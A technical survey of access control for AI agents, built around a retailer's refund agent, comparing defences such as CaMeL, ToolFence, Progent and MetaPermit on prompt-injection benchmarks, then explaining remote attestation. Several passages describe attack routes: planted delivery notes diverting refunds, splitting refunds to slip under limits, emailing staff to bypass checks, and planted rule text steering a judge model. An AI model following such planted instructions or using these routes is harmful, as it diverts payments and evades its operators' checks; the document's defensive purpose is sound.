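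A guard beside the model can block the email, but it can't detect that the request came from the invitation unless another component tracks the source of text. A wrapper around the email tool can forbid outside recipients, but it can't distinguish this message from one the user asked for. A gateway at the email service receives a valid token and an outside address, so it must either refuse all outside emails or allow this one. A guard in the agent's runtime can make the right decision if it has a record of the text's source, but only a check at the email service can guarantee a refusal when the call bypasses the runtime.

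The example is a thought experiment, but the reasoning doesn't depend on measurements. The recommended design checks tool calls in several places. For a retailer with three tools, two may be enough: a guard in the runtime that can read the ticket, and a gateway in front of the payment service that enforces the limit.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) splits the work of checking a tool call between a client and a central server. The developer adds the client to the agent's program with about ten lines of code. The client intercepts each tool call, sends the details to the server and enforces the server's decision. The server decides with fixed rules, a language model or a human reviewer. Its rules can refer to the agent's identity, the tool's arguments, the destination address and earlier calls in the session. One server can supervise agents on many machines.

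The central server makes it easier to manage rules and inspect decisions. However, the client runs inside the agent's program, so anyone who takes over that program can remove the client. The paper compares AgentGuard's features with those of ten other systems but reports no measured results, such as how many attacks AgentGuard stops, how many legitimate calls it refuses or how much delay it adds.

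*aiAuthZ* keeps the policy, user keys and service credentials on a separate machine, so an intruder on the agent's machine can't rewrite the rules or forge an approval. Skipping the check won't get a payment through if the payment service accepts only credentials that the agent never has.

### Delegated authority can only shrink

Suppose a clerk is responsible for the ticket and starts the agent to work on it. The agent's authority should be whatever the clerk may do, the agent may do and the clerk has delegated, all at once:

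`effective authority = user ∩ agent ∩ delegated`

The clerk may refund up to €500 on any German order, and the agent may refund up to €200 on its assigned ticket. The clerk delegates order 4471, a German order, to the agent until five o'clock, so the agent may refund up to €200 on that order until then. If the retailer cuts the clerk's limit to €50 at noon, the agent's limit should also fall to €50. That happens only if the system recomputes the intersection of these permissions at each call.

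The OpenID request has one subject, but the refund involves both an agent and a clerk. So the retailer has to choose where to put the clerk's identity, perhaps among the agent's properties, and write its rules to match.

If the agent hands work to a second agent, it can pass on only authority it already has. A helper that drafts the apology email needs to read the order and write to the customer, so it gets those permissions but can't issue refunds. If D₀ is the clerk's delegation and D₁ and D₂ are the authority after each handover, then D₀ ⊇ D₁ ⊇ D₂ must hold.

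Macaroons, a type of access token, enforce this with a keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. The issuer uses its secret to calculate a tag for the original token. To add a restriction such as "order 4471 only", the holder uses the current tag as the key and hashes the restriction:

`new tag = HMAC(old tag, restriction)`

The holder passes on the restrictions and the new tag but keeps the old tag. The recipient can add restrictions in the same way but can't remove one, because that would require the old tag, which nobody can work out from the new one. The service that issued the token recalculates the chain from its secret and checks that the final tag matches.

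Common platforms don't yet narrow authority this way. According to Surapani and colleagues, when one agent calls another in Amazon Bedrock Agents, it uses the permissions of its role, not a narrowed copy of what the user delegated. The Model Context Protocol relies mainly on OAuth, a standard for granting software limited access to an account. The protocol's authorisation rules cover the connection between a client and a tool server, but don't provide a way to narrow authority as it passes from one agent to the next. This gap matters less to an organisation with a single agent and a fixed set of tools.

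Limits can also disappear when a system turns a policy into a credential. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that merely permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and would just as readily send the summary to Bob. Every component has worked correctly, yet the restriction is gone. They state the requirement as a subset relation, which in simplified form reads:

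`effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the policy allows`

For the retailer, a credential that grants only a general permission to issue refunds fails this test unless the enforcement point or the payment service also checks the order and amount.

### How long an "allow" lasts

These checks happen at particular moments, such as at each tool call or when the system receives notice of a change, although vendors often describe them as "continuous". Between checks, the system relies on earlier results.

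Surapani and colleagues discuss caching decisions by agent, tool and scope to save time. But if a refund decision is stored without the amount, the system may reuse the "allow" for €80 when the agent asks for €350. The system must also discard a cached decision when the ticket closes, the delegation changes or somebody edits the policy.

A token is another. Many services accept a signed token without contacting its issuer, provided the signature is valid and the token hasn't expired. Suppose a token lasts 15 minutes, an agent makes two calls a second, and the retailer revokes the agent's access just after issuing the token. If nobody rechecks, the agent can still make

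`15 × 60 × 2 = 1,800 calls`

before the token expires. If revocation comes at a random point in the token's life, the average is 900. A one-minute token reduces the maximum to 120, but the agent has to renew it 15 times as often.

The retailer can also shorten the lag by having the payment service check the token with the issuer at every call, which adds a network request. Alternatively, the issuer can send a revocation signal to every service that accepts its tokens. The lag is then the time the signal takes to arrive, but a service that misses the signal will accept the token until it expires.

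Checking the ticket at each call also helps, because the rules block a refund on a closed ticket even if the token is valid for another ten minutes. The figure of 1,800 applies where the token is the only control.

Surapani and colleagues propose a test for these cases. A user lets an agent query a database for an hour but withdraws permission after 45 minutes. Queries made before the withdrawal must succeed, and one at minute 50 must fail, even if the agent has kept a copy of its credential. The test also covers a query already running when the user withdraws permission.

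How far an action has gone determines what revocation can still stop. As Zhou and Zhang explain, revoking access to a data source blocks future reads, but the agent may already have stored the data. Cancelling the agent's credential doesn't cancel a request that a service has already accepted, and nobody can recall an email that the customer has received.

### Between the check and the payment

A decision can be out of date by the time the action runs. For example, the decision point may check that the ticket is open, but a colleague could close it before the payment goes out. The payment service can narrow this gap by checking the ticket again as it pays. The target of the action can also change. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that identifies the exact object before the decision and confirms at execution that the action reaches the same object.

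Spending limits can fail when several calls arrive together. Suppose the retailer caps total refunds on a ticket at €200 and two agents each propose €150. Both checks read a running total of zero and pass, so the retailer pays €300. To prevent this, the system must check the remaining amount and reserve the refund in a single step that no other call can interrupt. The first agent then reserves €150, and the second finds only €50 left. Batches carry the same risk, because the OpenID format lets an enforcement point send several requests at once, but the decision point treats them as independent and may evaluate them in parallel.

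A lost reply causes a different problem. The agent requests an €80 payment, the connection times out, and nobody knows whether the customer got the money. Conventional software solves this by giving the operation a fixed identifier. If the program sends the request again with the same identifier, the payment service detects the duplicate and doesn't pay twice.

Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may plan again after a timeout instead of repeating the same request. It might ask for two €40 refunds or switch to another tool, and then the identifier would no longer match. The retailer should keep the original €80 reserved until the payment service confirms what happened. Revoking the agent's access would block a retry but wouldn't reveal whether the first payment went through.

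### What to tell the agent after a refusal

After a refusal, the host has to give the model a reply, which the model uses to choose its next step. If the reply is just "error", the model may try the same call again. A reply such as "refunds above €200 require approval" lets the model explain the delay to the customer, but the model can also use it to split a €350 refund into €200 and €150, each of which would satisfy `small_refund`. A detailed explanation is therefore safe only if the policy also limits the running total of refunds.

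Gazitt and colleagues show a response with separate explanations for the administrator and the user. The administrator gets the identifier of the policy that the request failed, while the user learns only that their privileges are insufficient. An agent should probably get something closer to the user's version, plus any legitimate next step, such as waiting for a supervisor. The full reason belongs in the log, where a person can find it and challenge the decision.

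The retailer should also watch for repeated refusals. *aiAuthZ* counts only allowed calls towards an agent's quota, so an attacker can't block legitimate work by using up the quota with requests that fail. But this also means the quota doesn't limit how often a manipulated agent can probe the rules. A separate count of refusals would detect this probing.

### Calls that never reach the check

An enforcement point controls only the calls that pass through it. If the support agent can also run programs, it may find a credential in a configuration file and contact the payment service directly. The rules for `issue_refund` would then have no effect.

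The retailer can close the direct route by keeping payment credentials off the agent's machine and blocking its network access to everything except the enforcement point. Indirect routes are harder to find. An agent that can email anyone might ask someone in the finance department to issue the refund by hand. The payment service would receive a genuine request from an authorised employee, so `send_email` needs its own rule that limits it to the customer on the ticket.

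## Where do the attributes come from, and how well do the checks work?

The retailer's refund rule relies on an order's ticket, the ticket's status and the refund amount. A decision point can apply the rule correctly and still approve a bad refund if one of these values is wrong. Someone may have entered a false value, a true value may have gone out of date, or a language model may have misjudged what the customer wanted. The likely failure depends on the attribute's source.

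| Supplier | Example | Who could falsify it | How it goes stale | What a wrong value does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity system or registry | The agent's owner, role and tools | An administrator, or an intruder using an administrator's account | The agent gains a tool and nobody updates the record | The agent keeps authority it should have lost |
| Data label | "Contains payment details" | Anyone who can edit the label or copy the data without it | Someone adds a card number to a public file | The system releases private data or blocks harmless requests |
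| Environment | The time, the network, the ticket's status | Whoever controls the clock, the connection or the ticket database | A colleague closes the ticket after the lookup | The retailer pays a refund on a closed ticket |
| Session history | Files read, refunds already paid | Whoever controls the program that keeps the record | The record omits a parallel call or an earlier session | A forbidden combination looks like two ordinary calls |
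| A model's judgement | "This refund fits the request" | Anyone whose text the model reads | The customer changes the request | The system approves a diverted action or refuses a proper one |

A registry can become outdated when an agent's access changes. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments. The approval no longer matches what the agent can do, even though nobody has deployed new code. They recommend approving an agent again whenever its set of tools changes. An unregistered agent is a worse problem, because its calls may arrive under a generic key with no owner or role for a rule to check.

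As with the missing chargeback value, a rule against opening private files won't match a file with no label, so the safer policy treats unlabelled files as private. A single label for a whole record can also be too coarse. The retailer's order record contains a price the retailer set and a delivery note the customer typed, and only the price should influence a refund.

For values that change, the information point can return the time of the lookup along with the value, and the policy can set a maximum age:

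`now − ticket.status_read_at ≤ 5 seconds`

A check can safely use a day-old record of who owns the agent, but a ticket status from the morning is a poor basis for paying a refund that afternoon, because the status may have changed.

### Attributes that an agent supplies about itself

Suppose the retailer adds the condition `purpose = "missing parcel"` and lets the model fill in the purpose. A planted note that gets the model to request the refund can also get it to enter "missing parcel", so the condition gives no protection. An agent's claim that an action is low-risk, or that a supervisor has agreed to it, has the same weakness. Surapani and colleagues warn that without trustworthy facts about purpose, sensitivity and origin, an ABAC system either refuses too much or relies on values from the model it is supposed to control.

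The retailer's own records can supply most of these facts, and remote attestation can support a claim about which program is running. Purpose is harder to establish because no database records what a customer meant.

The agent's own statement of its purpose still has some use. The system can refuse a call if the agent declares a purpose that the policy forbids. If the system logs declared purposes, investigators can also compare them with what the agent did.

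### A private file, then an email

An office assistant may need to read its user's files and send email. Surapani and colleagues point out that it can read a private file and email the contents, because each call is permitted on its own.

A history attribute is the simplest remedy. When the assistant opens a private file, the host sets `session.read_private = true`, and a rule then blocks any email to an outside address for the rest of the session. This stops the assistant from leaking the file by email in that session, but it also blocks harmless emails, such as a lunch invitation. The rule doesn't work if the assistant sends the email in a new session or asks a second agent to send it.

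Surapani and colleagues propose a similar rule, under which an agent that has read untrusted text needs fresh authorisation before it can write anything. The rule would apply to the support agent on almost every ticket, because each order record includes an untrusted delivery note.

Origin labels are more precise. They record which inputs influenced each argument, so a rule can distinguish an email containing the private file from an email about lunch. A label can cover confidentiality (who may read the value) and integrity (who could have written or altered it). When a program combines two values, the result takes the origins of both:

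`origins(c) = origins(a) ∪ origins(b)`

A rule can block an email if its body comes from a salary file and the recipient's address comes from a web page. The same rule can allow an email if its body comes from a lunch menu and the user typed the address, even if the assistant opened the salary file earlier.

This works well for ordinary programs, where an engineer can follow a value from one line to the next. A language model processes its whole input together, so any part of the input may have influenced any word of the output. The cautious approach gives each output the labels of everything the model has read. After a few steps, every argument carries every label, and the system again blocks the lunch invitation.

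The host could instead look for an exact match, for example by checking that the 80 in a refund request also appears in the order's price field. That works for amounts and account numbers but fails when the model paraphrases a private file. Surapani and colleagues describe tracking influence through summaries and stored memory as an open problem. Memory needs particular care because text from a hostile web page can return weeks later as part of the agent's own notes. The host has to store the origin label with the text, or the agent will trust the page's text as much as its own records.

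### Limits on accumulated information

The retailer can cap the refunds on a ticket by adding them up, but it has no comparable way to add up information. In a well-known attack on statistical databases, someone asks for the total salary of a ten-person department, then for the total of everyone except one employee. Each answer is only a total, but subtracting the second from the first reveals that employee's salary.

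Agents can combine facts in less tidy ways. An order record gives a customer's address, and an email in the same ticket mentions that she will be abroad until the 17th. The agent has permission to read both, and together they identify an empty house. If `facts(A)` means everything that someone could work out from A, then in such cases

`facts(A ∪ B) ⊋ facts(A) ∪ facts(B)`

so a system can approve A and B separately and still give away something it would never have approved.

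A single permitted reading can reveal information the agent is not allowed to see. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), which presents an access control framework for agents, describes an agent that may see this week's calendar but not next week's. If a meeting is marked "weekly", the agent can infer part of next week's calendar. In their view, access control cannot prevent this kind of inference.

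Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for agent authorisation and found that limits on accumulated information were the least satisfied. Of the ten families of mechanisms they rated, eight did not meet this requirement at all, and two, information-flow control and provenance tokens, met it partially. Nothing they reviewed limits the total information an agent uses based on its original task, so a check on each call will not reveal a violation, though a later audit may. Their ratings cover the literature they reviewed, and an unpublished commercial system could do better.

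The requirement is hard to meet because a system would have to estimate what the agent could infer from everything it has read, then decide how much of that the task justifies. A more practical option is for the retailer to limit the number of orders an agent reads per ticket, remove fields the agent doesn't need, and start each ticket with an empty context. These cruder measures give the agent less to infer from, but two records may be enough to identify the empty house.

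### What AgentDojo and AgentDyn measure

Researchers test these checks by giving an agent ordinary tasks, planting hostile instructions in the material it reads, and counting the outcomes. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, provides working tools for office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and software then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded.

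AgentDyn, an extension from 2026, adds tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. Its tasks are more open-ended, take more steps, and run in an environment that changes as the agent works. Some of the instructions the agent finds along the way are legitimate. For example, a website might email a verification code and tell the user to enter it on the next page. A defence that ignores every instruction in retrieved text would fail such a task.

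Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, used 949 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo and 560 from AgentDyn. They tried each pair with five standard wordings of the attack, which gives (949 + 560) × 5 = 7,545 cases. Two rates summarise the results:

```
attack success  = cases where the attacker reached the goal / all cases
task completion = cases where the agent finished the user's task / all cases
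```

A low attack success rate may mean that a defence protected the agent's work, or that the agent did too little for an attack to succeed. An agent that refuses to do anything has a rate of zero. Ma and colleagues also report the share of cases in which the agent finished the task and the attack failed, which an agent cannot raise by doing nothing.

### Permissions written before the task

The refund rule can check an amount, but not whether this customer asked for a refund. Researchers have tried several ways of judging whether an action fits the task. The methods differ mainly in when a person or model makes the judgement and what they have read by then.

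In AC4A, the user grants permissions in advance. Each permission pairs an operation with a set of resources, which the application arranges in a hierarchy. Permission to read the calendar for one day looks like this:

`Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15), read`

When the agent makes a call, the application works out which permissions the call needs, and AC4A subtracts the ones the agent has. If any remain, AC4A refuses the call. For example, a call that needs permission for 1–10 October goes ahead if the agent has permission for 1–5 and 6–10 October. The same method works for agents that use a browser, where the resources are parts of a web page.

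Sharma and Grossman make the user responsible for judging the task. They assume that the user grants the right permissions and that the application maps calls to resources accurately. A user who grants access to a whole month for a task that needs one day exposes the other days. Their demonstrations, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking, illustrate how the permissions work but don't measure how often an attack succeeds.

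CSAgent uses rules that depend on the user's intent. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of deleting a file. The rule checks the file's path if the user asked to remove a particular file, or checks for a backup if the user asked for a general clean-up. During development, a language model predicts what users might want and drafts the rules, which developers can review and correct. When the agent runs, a model works out the intent from the user's request, and a service in the operating system applies the matching rules.

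Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent blocked more than 99.36% of attacks across three benchmarks, while task completion fell by 9.33%. Its rules don't change between runs, but which rule applies still depends on how a model interprets the request. Ma and colleagues point out that an unanticipated request has no matching rule.

### Policies written for each task

*Progent* (2025), a system for restricting agents' privileges, has a model write a policy when the user's request arrives, so nobody has to predict every request in advance. It includes prompts for setting the restrictions and for considering, after a tool returns a result, whether they need to change. Ordinary code then applies the resulting rules about tools and their arguments.

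The updates are useful because an agent often learns what it needs only after it starts, but an attacker could exploit them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that a tool result with planted instructions may cause the update to loosen the restrictions. Ma and colleagues describe a version of *Progent* that can only tighten a task's policy unless the user approves an expansion. That would prevent the attack but require more approval prompts. The two accounts probably refer to different versions of *Progent*.

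Ma and colleagues cite results in which *Progent* reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. But policies written by a model can vary between runs. Gong and colleagues had a model write policies for the same functions several times, using the setting that should make its output most repeatable. The policies had an average similarity of 0.76, where 1 means identical. Similarity was 0.91 for structure but only 0.60 for meaning. These scores don't show how often the policies' decisions would differ, because two differently written policies can refuse the same calls, but the variation makes a policy harder to review in advance.

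*Progent* also checks only tool calls. An attack that changes what the agent tells the user without making it call a tool gets past *Progent* and every other control that acts at the tool call. For example, a planted note could lead the support agent to give a customer false advice about her legal rights, and the refund rules would not apply.

### Plans fixed before the agent reads untrusted text

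CaMeL, which researchers introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. Another model extracts information from emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but it can't change the program. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. For a refund, the program might be:

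```
order  = read_order(assigned_order)
reason = extract_reason(order.note)
issue_refund(order.id, order.price)
```

A hostile delivery note can change `reason`, but it can't add a second refund or replace `order.id`, even if the model doesn't detect the attack.

A fixed program works poorly when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. In tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with either of the two main models. With one of them, MiniMax-M2.7, CaMeL stopped the attack but left the task unfinished in 5,581 of the 7,545 cases, or 74%. In 4,706 of those, the agent made at most two tool calls. It typically fetched some information, then stopped before doing what the user had asked. CaMeL's attack success rate of 0.27% with this model is therefore weak evidence of how well it protects work that an agent completes.

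Those results also depend on the model and on who ran the test. Ma and colleagues cite a 77% completion rate on AgentDojo from the original CaMeL paper. Their own AgentDojo results for CaMeL, weighted by the number of cases, average 67% with Qwen3-235B and 41% with MiniMax-M2.7. Li and colleagues measured 43.1% with Qwen3-max on tasks without attacks. The conditions differed, but some models evidently have trouble writing the complete program that CaMeL requires.

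ToolFence, the system by Li and colleagues, also makes its plan before the agent reads untrusted text, but it allows reviewed additions later. An isolated model reads the user's request and the approved tool descriptions, then lists the calls the task should need. For each sensitive argument, the plan either fixes a value or names the place it must come from. A plan for the €80 refund might be:

```
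tool:     issue_refund, at most once
order:    must equal the order on the assigned ticket
amount:   must match the price field returned by read_order
comment:  free
```

This is a practical origin label. The price and the delivery note both come from `read_order`, but only the price field can supply the amount. With Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%, and the completion rate for tasks without attacks fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%.

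Li and colleagues then removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed, using Llama3.3-70B on another benchmark. Without the checks on arguments, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the option to add permissions during the task, completion fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, lower than the 40.1% achieved by the agent with no defence. A plan that cannot be extended may therefore prevent more useful work than the attacks do.

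An origin check can show that the user supplied an account number, but not whether someone deceived the user, and better software won't remove this limit. In one banking task, the user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". ToolFence accepted the number because it came from the approved source. The strictest version of ToolFence let through five of 285 unauthorised calls, all of them in this task.

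ToolFence was much less effective against long attacks that spread their instructions over several records. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks, 29.4% still succeeded with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3% without a defence. Li and colleagues explain that scattered instructions can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the work, so the reviewing model may grant too broad a permission. They did not test ToolFence on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks.

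### MetaPermit's five attributes

MetaPermit combines a model's judgement with fixed rules. Before each tool call, a language model reads the user's request, the tool's description, the proposed arguments and the results of earlier calls. It then chooses a value for each of five attributes:

| Attribute | Question for the model | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| `intent_is_action` | Does the user want an action, or only a conversation? | true, false |
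| `intent_clarity` | How clear is the user's goal? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| `intent_risk` | Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data? | high, low |
| `intent_tool_alignment` | Does the tool serve the goal? | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned |
| `intent_input_alignment` | Does the request justify the arguments? | aligned, misaligned |

Ordinary code applies the following rules in order and stops at the first match:

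```
1. deny   if the user wants no action
2. deny   if the request is incomprehensible
3. deny   if the tool is misaligned
4. deny   if the arguments are misaligned
5. deny   if the request is ambiguous and the risk is high
6. deny   if the tool is only supporting and the risk is high
7. allow  if the risk is low
8. allow  if the request is clear and the tool is direct or a prerequisite
9. deny   otherwise
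```

The attributes have 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 possible combinations, and only eight of them lead to "allow". An auditor can list all 96, whereas a language model has too many possible outputs to list. If the model returns an unreadable answer, the system denies the call.

Suppose the customer asks for her €80 back. The model should find a clear request, a high-risk action, a direct tool and aligned arguments, so rule 8 allows the refund. If a planted note redirects the refund to a stranger's order, the arguments no longer fit the request and rule 4 denies it. MetaPermit can also catch a case that the retailer's earlier rules allow. If the customer asks only where her parcel is, and the note prompts an €80 refund on her own ticket, the tool does not serve her request and rule 3 should deny the refund.

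However, a €300 refund will also pass if the customer clearly asks for it, because MetaPermit compares the call with the user's wishes. The retailer must therefore keep its own €200 limit. Ma and colleagues also assume that the user is honest and the author of the retrieved text is hostile, but at a shop the same customer may be both.

### What MetaPermit's results support

With Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit reduced attack success from 26.49% to 0% over the 7,545 cases. Task completion fell from 62.37% to 50.13%. The results differed greatly between the two benchmarks, as the case-weighted averages in the last two columns show. IPIGuard, the other defence in the comparison, restricts the agent to a planned sequence of tools.

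| Defence, with Qwen3-235B | Attack success | Task completion | Completion on AgentDojo | Completion on AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.49% | 62.37% | 64.7% | 58.5% |
| CaMeL | 0.46% | 42.21% | 67.1% | 0% |
| IPIGuard | 3.14% | 41.96% | 62.4% | 7.3% |
| MetaPermit | 0% | 50.13% | 71.2% | 14.5% |

On AgentDojo, the agent finished more tasks with MetaPermit than without it, presumably because attacks no longer diverted it. On AgentDyn, the agent finished about three-quarters fewer tasks with MetaPermit. Completion fell from 45.11% to 9.33% in shopping, from 61.00% to 14.80% in daily life and from 69.11% to 19.22% on GitHub.

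Ma and colleagues derived the attributes from patterns in AgentDojo's tasks and then tested them on AgentDojo, which may explain part of this gap. AgentDyn is therefore the better test of whether the method works on new tasks. The rules also seem poorly suited to open-ended requests. For example, "Settle this complaint" is ambiguous and a refund is high-risk, so rule 5 could block a sensible payment.

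The agent finished the task and resisted the attack in 50.1% of cases with MetaPermit and 50.9% with no defence, so MetaPermit did not increase the amount of work finished safely. It eliminated successful attacks, but the share of cases with neither a successful attack nor a finished task rose from about 23% to 50%. That may be a good trade-off for a bank, but it does not let the agent work normally under attack.

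The advertised improvement of "up to 109%" in task completion compares MetaPermit with CaMeL. With MiniMax-M2.7, MetaPermit completed 53.92% of tasks and CaMeL completed 25.83%. The agent with no defence completed 62.77%. Ma and colleagues ran the rival systems themselves, using adapters for models that the systems' developers may not have planned for. They explain the adapters and examine the failures in detail, but an independent team might have tuned the rivals differently.

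The claim that no attacks were executed holds for the two main models. With MiniMax-M2.7, the benchmark's software counted six successes against MetaPermit, but Ma and colleagues found that the model had only mentioned the attacker's text in its reasoning while rejecting it, and had made no harmful call. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the software counted about 113 successes, a rate of 1.50% overall and 5.83% in banking. Because the same model served as both agent and judge, a retailer that chooses a cheaper model for its agent may also weaken the check.

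Ma and colleagues also claim that retrieved text cannot influence `intent_is_action` and `intent_clarity`, because these depend only on the user's request. In the system they tested, however, one model infers all five attributes together from an input that includes the results of earlier tool calls. Their prompt includes an instruction to treat those results as untrusted, but the results could still influence both attributes.

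The paper's own probe casts doubt on the claim. It gave the judge 95 harmful calls directly, along with text that contained the rules and instructions to choose favourable values. `intent_is_action` changed to a permissive value in two calls (2.1%) and `intent_clarity` in one (1.1%). The judge's answers also vary by chance, so the planted text may not have caused these changes. A separate model call that receives only the user's request would settle the question, and MetaPermit's design allows for one.

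The same probe is the best evidence for MetaPermit, because it tests the check without relying on the agent to fall for the attack. None of the 95 calls got through. `intent_risk` changed in 16.8% of them, but the attributes that compare the tool and its arguments with the request remained stable. This result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of about 3%. The probe also used MiniMax-M2.7, which resisted most attacks without any defence. An attacker who could refine the text over many attempts might do better.

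The claim that MetaPermit's decisions are "31% more consistent" comes from a small test in which Ma and colleagues submitted 50 authorisation queries 20 times each. MetaPermit gave the same verdict in all 20 runs for 21 queries (42%) and changed its verdict at least once on the other 29. A model that answered "permit" or "deny" directly was consistent on 16 queries (32%). The 31% is the relative increase from 16 to 21.

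The fixed rules did help. All five attributes stayed the same for only three queries, but for 18 others the changes didn't affect the verdict. It is less clear how much of the advantage over the direct judge comes from this design, because the comparison didn't give both systems the same guidance. The printed prompts differ in much more than the form of the answer, which Ma and colleagues describe as the only difference between the two systems. MetaPermit's prompt defines each value and warns at length about untrusted tool results, while the direct judge's prompt is a few lines long and lacks that warning.

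A smaller experiment suggests that explaining refusals helps the agent complete more tasks. In 70 cases, the agent completed 60% of the tasks when MetaPermit explained which condition had failed, and 50% when it blocked calls silently. The attack success rate was 0% with explanations and 2.86% without them, a difference of only two cases.

### When is the protection worth the lost work?

These benchmarks put an attack in every case, whereas most of a retailer's tickets contain none. Let p be the share of tickets with an attack, L the loss from a successful attack and V the value of a completed task. If the overall results for Qwen3-235B applied to every ticket, MetaPermit would be worthwhile when

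`p × 0.265 × L > 0.122 × V`

With one attack per 1,000 tickets, the check would pay for itself only if the loss L were more than about 460 times V, the cost of an unfinished ticket. The retailer's existing rules cap the loss at €200 per ticket, so V would have to be less than about €0.43. For an agent that can transfer €50,000, V would have to be less than about €109.

The calculation is rough because completion without attacks may fall by a different amount, and criminals who find a weakness will use it more than once in 1,000 tickets. The retailer can also reduce the harm from mistaken refusals by sending refused refunds to a clerk, so that a mistake takes a few minutes of the clerk's time instead of leaving the complaint unresolved.

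## How does remote attestation prove what code a machine is running?

The checks on tool calls are software, so an intruder who can alter the support program can also remove its checks. A payment service that receives a refund request may therefore need evidence that the approved program sent it. A modified server could send back the approved program's hash, so the machine has to hash each piece of software before running it, store the result where that software can't change it, and sign the result with a key the software can't access.

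### Hashing each component before it runs

A computer starts in stages. Code in read-only memory loads the bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel loads the support program. In a procedure called measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it. It then adds the hash to a protected register, which software can extend but not overwrite:

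`new = H(old ‖ H(component))`

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The register returns to zero only when the machine restarts. With invented four-character hashes (a real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters), an approved start might look like this:

```
component     its hash    new register value
bootloader    3fa1        H(0000 ‖ 3fa1) = 8c20
kernel        b7d4        H(8c20 ‖ b7d4) = 51e9
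program       09ce        H(51e9 ‖ 09ce) = e47a
```

Now suppose an intruder alters the kernel and leaves the rest alone:

```
component     its hash    new register value
bootloader    3fa1        H(0000 ‖ 3fa1) = 8c20
kernel        62f8        H(8c20 ‖ 62f8) = d31b
program       09ce        H(d31b ‖ 09ce) = 7a05
```

The support program is unchanged, but the final value is 7a05 instead of e47a. Loading the same components in another order would also change the final value, because each step depends on the value before it.

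The altered kernel can still record a false hash for the support program, for example by adding 09ce to the register while loading something else. But it can't remove its own hash, because the bootloader recorded that before the kernel ran. To hide the change, the intruder would have to find an input that turns d31b into e47a, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with a real hash function.

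The final value shows that something changed but not what, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual hashes. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (Narayanan, Almási and colleagues, 2023) explains that the signed register authenticates this log. Whoever checks the machine recalculates the final value from the log, and if the result matches the register, nobody has added, removed or reordered an entry. The log can be stored on an ordinary disk.

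No earlier stage measures the code in read-only memory, so the checker has to trust the manufacturer. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call such a component a root of trust in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023 as RFC 9334. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from this document.

### The signed report and the key behind it

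A distant party can rely on the register's value only if a key outside the software's reach signs it. In AMD's SEV-SNP, this key belongs to a small separate processor on the same chip. SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others, from the hypervisor, the cloud company's software that runs it. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe the signed report, which is about 1 KB long. A simplified one for the support program might contain:

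```
measurement:       e47a
debugging:         off
firmware version:  12
report data:       H(nonce ‖ public key)
signature:         made with this chip's key
```

AMD calculates the measurement slightly differently from the example above. The small processor loads the virtual machine's initial memory page by page, and for each page it hashes the previous value together with the page's contents, address, type and permissions. The same code at a different address therefore gives a different measurement.

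The chip derives its signing key from its firmware version and from secrets that AMD fuses into the silicon. Each chip therefore has its own key, which changes when its firmware changes, so a verifier can reject reports from firmware with known vulnerabilities. This depends on nobody extracting the fused secrets, and Asad and colleagues cite researchers who did so on an older generation of chips.

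The payment service has never seen this particular chip's key, so it needs certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party or device. AMD's certificates form a chain:

`AMD root key → AMD intermediate key → this chip's key → report`

Each key signs the next item in the chain, so the verifier can start with AMD's root key and follow the signatures down to the report. It uses a saved copy of the root key because a verifier that downloads the key each time could receive an attacker's key. The verifier also checks AMD's list of revoked certificates.

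These checks show only that genuine AMD hardware produced the report. The verifier must still compare the measurement with the approved value, confirm that debugging is off, and check that the firmware is recent enough.

### Why the verifier sends a random number

An intruder could save a valid report from Monday, replace the support program on Tuesday and then present Monday's report. To prevent this, the verifier sends a random number used only once, called a nonce, which the machine must include in the signed report. The verifier can then reject Monday's report because it doesn't contain Tuesday's nonce.

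The intruder could also have the altered server pass the nonce to a server running the approved program, then present that server's fresh report as its own. Tying the report to an encryption key defends against this. The approved program creates a key pair inside its protected memory and includes the public key's hash in the report data. If the payment service encrypts its messages to that key, the altered server can forward them but can't read them.

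An attestation report includes 64 bytes that the software supplies and the hardware signs without checking. In an example from *Arca* (2026), a design for running applications in protected containers, these bytes hold a hash of the application's public key and its container's identifier. If an attacker takes over the program before it requests a report, the report may certify the attacker's key.

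A nonce shows that the machine signed the report recently, but the measurements inside may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine can store values at boot and sign them later. A server that has run since January can answer today's nonce with January's measurements, and the checks will succeed.

### Attesters, verifiers and relying parties

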